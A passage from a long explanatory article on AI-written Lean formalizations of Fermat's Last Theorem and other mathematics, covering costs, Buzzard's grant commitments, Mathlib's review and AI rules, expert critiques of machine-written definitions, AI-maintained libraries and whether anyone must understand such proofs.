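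In a comment to Anthropic, he added that AI-written formal mathematics had become robust enough to build on. In February he had asked how a library of such code would collapse. Claude's theorems depend on one another in many layers, and they did not collapse. But the test was favourable, because the agents worked for only 11 days and on statements that nobody could change. A library has to keep working through years of changes to Lean and to its own definitions.

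### What it may have cost

Buzzard had £1 million for five years, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in 11 days. Anthropic has not disclosed the cost. It says the run produced about six billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that language models write, and the model was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000, based on that model's public price of $50 per million output tokens.

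The $300,000 figure is a rough guide at best. Anthropic's own costs are lower than its prices, but the figure leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read, which can be large, as it may have been for Meta's textbook. It also leaves out salaries and probably the failed attempts. The true cost at public prices could easily be several times as much, which might well exceed Buzzard's grant.

The $300,000 figure is still useful for judging the estimates one could have made in the spring. Thirteen million lines for a proof of 2,000 to 3,000 pages is between 4,300 and 6,500 lines a page, close to the 5,000 of the sphere packing papers, so an estimate of length based on those papers would have been about right. But $300,000 is only about 2 cents a line, compared with 77 cents for the textbook and a little over 16 cents for the First Proof problems. Even if the real figure were five times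 as high, a line would have cost less than it did in March.

Smaller formalization projects have become cheap enough for almost anyone. By the end of July, contributors to Prove2Me had formalized material from a textbook on bandit algorithms in 151,000 lines, using six agents and two subscriptions at about $200 each. Three Anthropic researchers with personal subscriptions later took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A university project would have to pay the same flat subscription price, though the computing may cost the company a different amount. Buzzard's project can now afford to try AI on large parts of the modern route.

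### The promises to the funder

Buzzard rejects the "naive reaction" that he has no work left. He agrees that Claude's proof achieves some of the aims of his grant and goes much further than he had promised in what it formalizes. His other commitments remain:

| Promise to the EPSRC | Status after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s | Exceeded by Claude as far as the theorem is concerned, but by the 1995 route; open for the modern route |
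| Add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib | Under way |
| Create a dynamic document for exploring the modern proof | Open |

Anthropic says that Claude's code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept, so it does not fulfil the second promise. For the third, Anthropic supplied web pages for browsing the code and a written walk-through, but these explain the 1995 proof. Buzzard doubts that the company will do the same for the modern proof, because he thinks it will probably consider its job done. In his post of 4 September, he sets no new target or date for the project and describes the Mathlib contributions and the document as the work still to do.

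The first promise has become an odd one. In Lean, it amounts to proving that a list of assumptions implies Fermat's Last Theorem. With an invented name for Claude's theorem, anyone can now do that in one line:

```lean
theorem flt_from_the_1980s
    (mazur : MazurTorsionTheorem) (fontaine : FontaineBound) :
    FermatLastTheorem :=
  claudes_theorem
```

Lean accepts this and at most warns that the proof never uses `mazur` or `fontaine`. Comparator would accept it too, because the statement is right and the proof adds no axioms. Before August, a proof of this statement would have shown that the project had succeeded, but now it shows nothing about whether the modern route has been formalized.

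The project needs a goal that does not follow from Fermat's Last Theorem, and its blueprint contains some good ones, such as the theorem that every hardly ramified mod p representation is reducible and the modularity lifting theorem over totally real fields. Both are about Galois representations in general, so Claude's theorem does not make either one easier to prove. They are also closer to what researchers in the Langlands program would use. But people would have to read the definitions in these statements carefully, which nobody had to do for Fermat's Last Theorem because it is about whole numbers.

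Claude's proof could shorten the project's list of assumptions. Buzzard intended to assume that the Frey representation is irreducible. Claude has proved this for primes from 17 up, and the older formalization covers the smaller exponents. Somebody would have to match Claude's definitions with the project's, but that is far less work than formalizing Mazur's paper.

The other half of the contradiction, that the representation is reducible, still needs most of the work that Buzzard had planned. Most of what Imperial College London's blueprint requires for potential modularity is old enough for the project to assume, and Sol's unit distance code already contains some of the class field theory. The exception is the modularity lifting theorem, since Claude proved a version over the rational numbers for its own argument, but the modern route needs one over larger fields.

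## Making machine-written code usable by mathematicians

After Claude's proof, Buzzard still had to deliver two things to his funder: the basic objects of modern number theory in Mathlib, and a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Both require more than correct code, because other mathematicians have to be able to find a definition, apply it to their own problems and rely on it to keep working.

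Claude's proof is far from that, and Anthropic accepts that it is not ready for Mathlib. The proof is about six times the size of Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so an average line takes about three times as much work. Buzzard compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores. He writes on Xena that Lean can be sluggish when he jumps between the files, even with 500 GB of memory, and that Anthropic's web pages are easier to explore.

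### How a theorem gets into Mathlib

Mathlib's maintainers do not aim to include all of mathematics. In *How to contribute to mathlib*, the Lean community asks contributors to consider first whether mathematics departments teach or study the material, and whether any maintainer knows the subject well enough to look after the code. Contributors then submit their work as small pull requests. Automatic tests reject anything that contains a `sorry` or fails to compile. Anyone may comment, official reviewers can recommend a request, and a maintainer gives final approval. A 30-line change is generally too long to count as "easy", and a change that adds a definition does not count as easy at any length. Requests from the Fermat project have their own label.

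The reviewers look for generality, a good fit with the rest of the library and code that is easy to maintain. The theorem about even numbers at the start of this account would fail on generality. Here it is next to the distributive law from Mathlib, both without their proofs:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)

theorem mul_add [Mul R] [Add R] [LeftDistribClass R] (a b c : R) :
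    a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c
```

The first theorem is about doubling natural numbers. The second covers any system `R` in which multiplication distributes over addition, including fractions, polynomials and square matrices, so nobody needs the first. The name `mul_add` also describes the formula, a product with a sum inside it. Someone who knows the naming rules can often guess a theorem's name.

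Reviewers often ask for more generality. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, describes submitting some lemmas about whole numbers with no common factor, such as x and x + 1. Mathlib defines this property in two ways: some multiples of the two numbers add up to 1, or only 1 and −1 divide both. The definitions agree for whole numbers but differ in some other number systems. The maintainers asked for the lemmas in both versions, although Tan needed only one.

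### Mathlib's rules on AI

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must state which tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and be able to vouch for all of it. According to its guide, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026. Mathlib asks people who do not want to learn Lean properly not to submit such code, because reviewing it would take the maintainers more effort than it was worth.

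Mathlib already had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025. Tan blames the autoformalization boom for a surge of submissions, some from people unaware of what its maintainers value. Good submissions wait longer as a result, including those from the Fermat project.

Claude's proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate. At Mathlib's average rate of growth, adding them all would take 40 years. Most of those lines would never belong in Mathlib, but number theorists do want some of the definitions and basic theorems. Mathlib's rules require whoever submits these to understand them first. AI can save Buzzard's team the typing, but it doesn't replace the expertise he has spent years teaching students.

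### What an expert review found

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) tested what happens when an expert reviews AI-written Lean as a contribution to a library. They used a theorem about cohomology groups, a numbered sequence of groups that measure how local data on a space fail to fit together globally. Grothendieck proved that, for a large class of spaces, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero. The researchers wrote the formal statement and gave a textbook proof to Claude Code, which finished a `sorry`-free version of about 5,000 lines in nine days.

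One of the two, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. The proof had the right overall structure, but only one of the AI's 62 definitions was done properly. Mathlib already had a version of that definition for open sets, so the AI had a good model to copy when extending it to closed sets.

Some of the other definitions just gave a new name to something simple. One said roughly that n is less than the dimension of a space. This looks harmless, but it hides the inequality from Lean's tactics, as in this simplified example:

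```lean
def BelowDim (n d : Nat) : Prop := n < d

example (n d : Nat) (h : BelowDim n d) : n ≤ d := by
  omega  -- fails
```

The tactic `omega` proves facts about inequalities between whole numbers. It would succeed if `h` were written as `n < d`, but it does not unfold `BelowDim`, so anyone who uses the definition has to unfold it every time.

Another definition duplicated one that Mathlib calls `sheafSections`. The AI named its copy `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, after the place in the proof where it needed the definition, although most of that name has nothing to do with what is defined. Its theorems were also too narrow. Where a person would have proved that x = y, the AI sometimes proved only that if x is 0 then y is 0, because that was all the next step needed.

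Claude and OpenAI's Codex spent two weeks responding to the review. They made all the specific changes to theorems that the reviewer had requested, even when this meant rewriting much of the code. But when asked to look for other things to generalize, they found almost nothing, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. When asked for a set of basic lemmas about cohomology, they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one. The resulting file was almost 800 lines long, whereas an expert would have chosen a few important properties.

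This was one project with one reviewer, and the tools predated the model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem by a few months, but it fits Buzzard's experience with Hilbert modular forms. It also suggests a sensible division of labour, in which experts choose the definitions and AI does the generalizing and renaming they ask for. AI companies recognize the problem too. After formalizing 26 textbooks in 500,000 lines of code, Meta (2026) listed turning that code into reusable infrastructure in Mathlib's style as a next step.

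Software can do part of the reviewing. For instance, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, a 2026 audit of AI-written Lean, counts a theorem as unoriginal if Lean can prove it from a single Mathlib theorem. It also checks whether the formal proofs reuse earlier results where the textbook does. Neither test shows whether a definition is the one later users will want.

### One definition written twice

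Tan compares human and AI versions of the same definition, the "quality" of a list of whole numbers that add up to 0. Quality compares the largest number in the list, ignoring signs, with the product of the primes that divide its members. For the list 1, 8 and −9, the largest number is 9 and the primes are 2 and 3, whose product is 6, so the quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23.

Coen Ramaekers conjectured that, for lists of any fixed length of at least 3, only finitely many have a quality above any given number greater than 1. In these lists, no two members may share a factor, and no smaller group of members may add up to 0. Three mathematicians disproved the conjecture for every length of 5 or more, and Tan formalized their work without AI. In September 2026 Tom Adamczewski published a disproof for length 4, which had been open. GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the code.

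Both formalizations have to define the quality of a whole collection of lists, which is the lowest number that only finitely many of them exceed. In simplified form, the AI's definition comes first and Tan's second:

```lean
def qualityLimsup : EReal :=
  limsup (fun t : {t // Admissible t} => quality t.1) cofinite

def quality (A : Set (Fin n → ℤ)) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  sInf {q | {t ∈ A | q < tupleQuality t}.Finite}
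```

The two definitions are equally short, but the AI's gives a single number for one collection of lists of length 4. Tan's applies to any collection `A` of lists of any length `n`, and Tan uses it to state three conjectures. Tan's definition also avoids limits, which makes theorems about it easier to prove. The AI unnecessarily named short formulas, including a function `a` that returns its input.

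Tan then rewrote the disproof for length 4 by hand, using the general definition. The disproof still worked, and Tan's library now covers every length from 4 up. So the AI's code was useful to another mathematician, but only after someone who understood the subject had rewritten it.

### Separate libraries for AI-written code

One way to protect Mathlib's reviewers is to put AI-written code in a separate library. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed one with no human review, in which a program would accept anything that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would drop all files that no longer compiled, and AI agents could repair and restore them. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, which quotes the plan in full, the blogger thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and would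 rather replace each broken proof with a `sorry`.

Tau Ceti is more ambitious. The organizations behind it include the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative. People write roadmaps that set out which mathematics to formalize and how, and AI systems write and review all the code. The reviewing systems are instructed to look for mistranslated definitions and for statements that are true only because they have no content. Every hour a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib, and agents repair any code the new version breaks.

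The organizers want the code to be correct and reusable, but they leave clarity and understanding to people. They do not submit code to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors may adapt it. They treat AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first, and expect confidence to grow as people and machines prove more theorems about these definitions. Buzzard suggested this test for reductive groups, and the organizers apply it to a whole library.

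Tau Ceti resembles the "sloplib" that Buzzard imagined in February but has higher standards. It is meant for foundational material, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would know, which includes much of what the Fermat project needs. Someone else would keep the code working, so Buzzard's team could concentrate on the definitions it wants in Mathlib.

*Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a smaller compromise in another field. The researchers formalized their own papers solely to verify them, but took more care over a shared library that others could build on. They rank that library below Mathlib and hope that students will learn the subject by improving it.

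### The document Buzzard promised

A proof in Mathlib would still not explain Fermat's Last Theorem to a reader, so Buzzard wants the blueprint to have nodes that open and close. A reader could start at the theorem, follow one branch down through the classification at 3 to Fontaine's estimate, and leave closed any step they were happy to accept.

In April 2026 the separate graphs for each chapter still prevented this. Better software could join them and mark which steps the project assumes. It could also extract most of the graph from finished Lean code, because the code records which theorems each proof uses.

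Choosing what to show is harder, because Claude's proof has 29,511 theorems and a graph of them all would be unreadable. If each node opened into ten others, five clicks would be enough to reach any theorem, but someone would have to choose ten steps at each level that make sense together. A list of dependencies also doesn't explain the idea of a proof. It can show that a claim about a prime p depends on a classification at 3, but not the reason, which is that members of a compatible family share their Frobenius polynomials.

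AI could draft these explanations, but the kernel can't check them. As with the exposition for the London workshop, even an expert could miss a false claim, and the document could then contain a wrong explanation next to a correct proof.

In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao describes a related experiment to see whether autoformalization can produce a useful new kind of mathematical artefact. He observes that few people have tried to organize the literature on a larger scale than the individual paper.

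### The Stacks Project

The largest test of whether people can build on code they have not read began in November 2026, when the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. It had passed 7,000 pages by 2020 (Martineau, 2022, *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete*). Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into roughly 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines a page. That is eight times as many lines per page as for Meta's combinatorics textbook but less than half as many as for Claude's proof.

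Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics, and that agents could now read the company's code and build on it. If he is right, the Fermat project could benefit, because it uses group schemes and moduli spaces, which belong to algebraic geometry. The half of the work that involves automorphic forms would remain, because the Stacks Project does not cover them.

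The source makes the code easier to trust. Specialists can compare the definitions in the code with the published text, and proving the theorems that follow tests those definitions. But this is a good test only if the agents have to prove every theorem as written. Meta's agents did not have to, and two wrong definitions remained in the code.

There is already some evidence of reuse. Axiom later announced a new proof of a theorem that Pierre Deligne proved in 1974, and Inc. Russia reports that the company used its own library of formalized mathematics. A better test would be for outsiders to build on the Stacks code, especially together with Mathlib. If the two define an object differently, someone has to prove that the definitions are equivalent and then transfer each theorem from one to the other. Ilin and Nugent warn that this can be harder than starting again.

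Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that bad engineering choices at the beginning make a library very hard for agents to extend. One of the company's Lean experts initially taught the agents taste, and Hong says they have since developed some of their own.

### Whether anyone has to understand the code

Mathematicians have always relied on results they have not checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and explains that no researcher can verify everything that new work depends on, so people trust authors they know and journals they respect. A check by a proof assistant's kernel is a better reason to believe a theorem than a journal's reputation. AI also produces proofs faster than people can referee them. Anthropic does not want formal proofs to replace readable ones, but suggests that formal proofs may be the only feasible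 way to keep up.

But somebody understands the results in a journal. A number theorist who uses Mazur's theorem without having read the proof can ask a specialist whether it extends to a new case. If an AI system finds and formalizes a new proof and nobody reads it, there is no specialist to ask. Tao calls the missing work "proof digestion", which includes simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to the literature. At the Stanford symposium, according to The Stanford Daily, he proposed judging a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". People can do that for Fermat's Last Theorem, but they learned the argument from thirty years of papers and lectures rather than from Claude's code.

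Tan goes further and argues that formalization itself should produce understanding. While formalizing the work on Ramaekers's conjecture, Tan found a step that relied on the claim that two numbers share no factor because one is the prime 101 and the other is larger. Tan found a case where the larger number is a multiple of 101. Tan also found the argument for one of the conditions hard to follow, and replaced it using the new idea that one can sometimes add several members of a list and treat them as a single number. This idea worked in both halves of the proof.

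An AI system would probably have caught the mistake about 101 as well, because Lean rejects a false step. But a system whose only goal is to finish would have had less reason to look for the simpler argument, because any proof that compiles meets that goal.

The best answer to Tan is that checking can come before understanding. Tan's own work on lists of length 4 started from an AI-written disproof. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, Scholze's challenge from 2020, is another example. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, slides on Leo de Moura's website, the team verified and simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. Scholze, who had small doubts about the proof beforehand, compared Lean to an assistant that helped him through a jungle. But people wrote that code over many months, and the simplifications may have come from the effort of writing it. Nobody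 gets that benefit from code an AI system produces in a few days unless they work through it afterward.

Whether a proof needs to be readable also depends on what people want to do with it. Anyone who only needs Fermat's Last Theorem as a fact can use Claude's proof without reading it. But the modern route exists because Khare, Wintenberger, Kisin and others understood Wiles's method well enough to change it, and a verified file that nobody could read would not have helped them much. AI can now do some of the work of adapting methods too. Nine days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Axiom extended his and Claude's method to two large classes of number fields, according to Inc. Russia.

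Yet Axiom published a 73-page paper with that code. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the company, had told Axios that Axiom pairs its formal proofs with human-readable ones (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The extension also assumes three published theorems, so specialists still have to compare Axiom's versions of them with the original papers.
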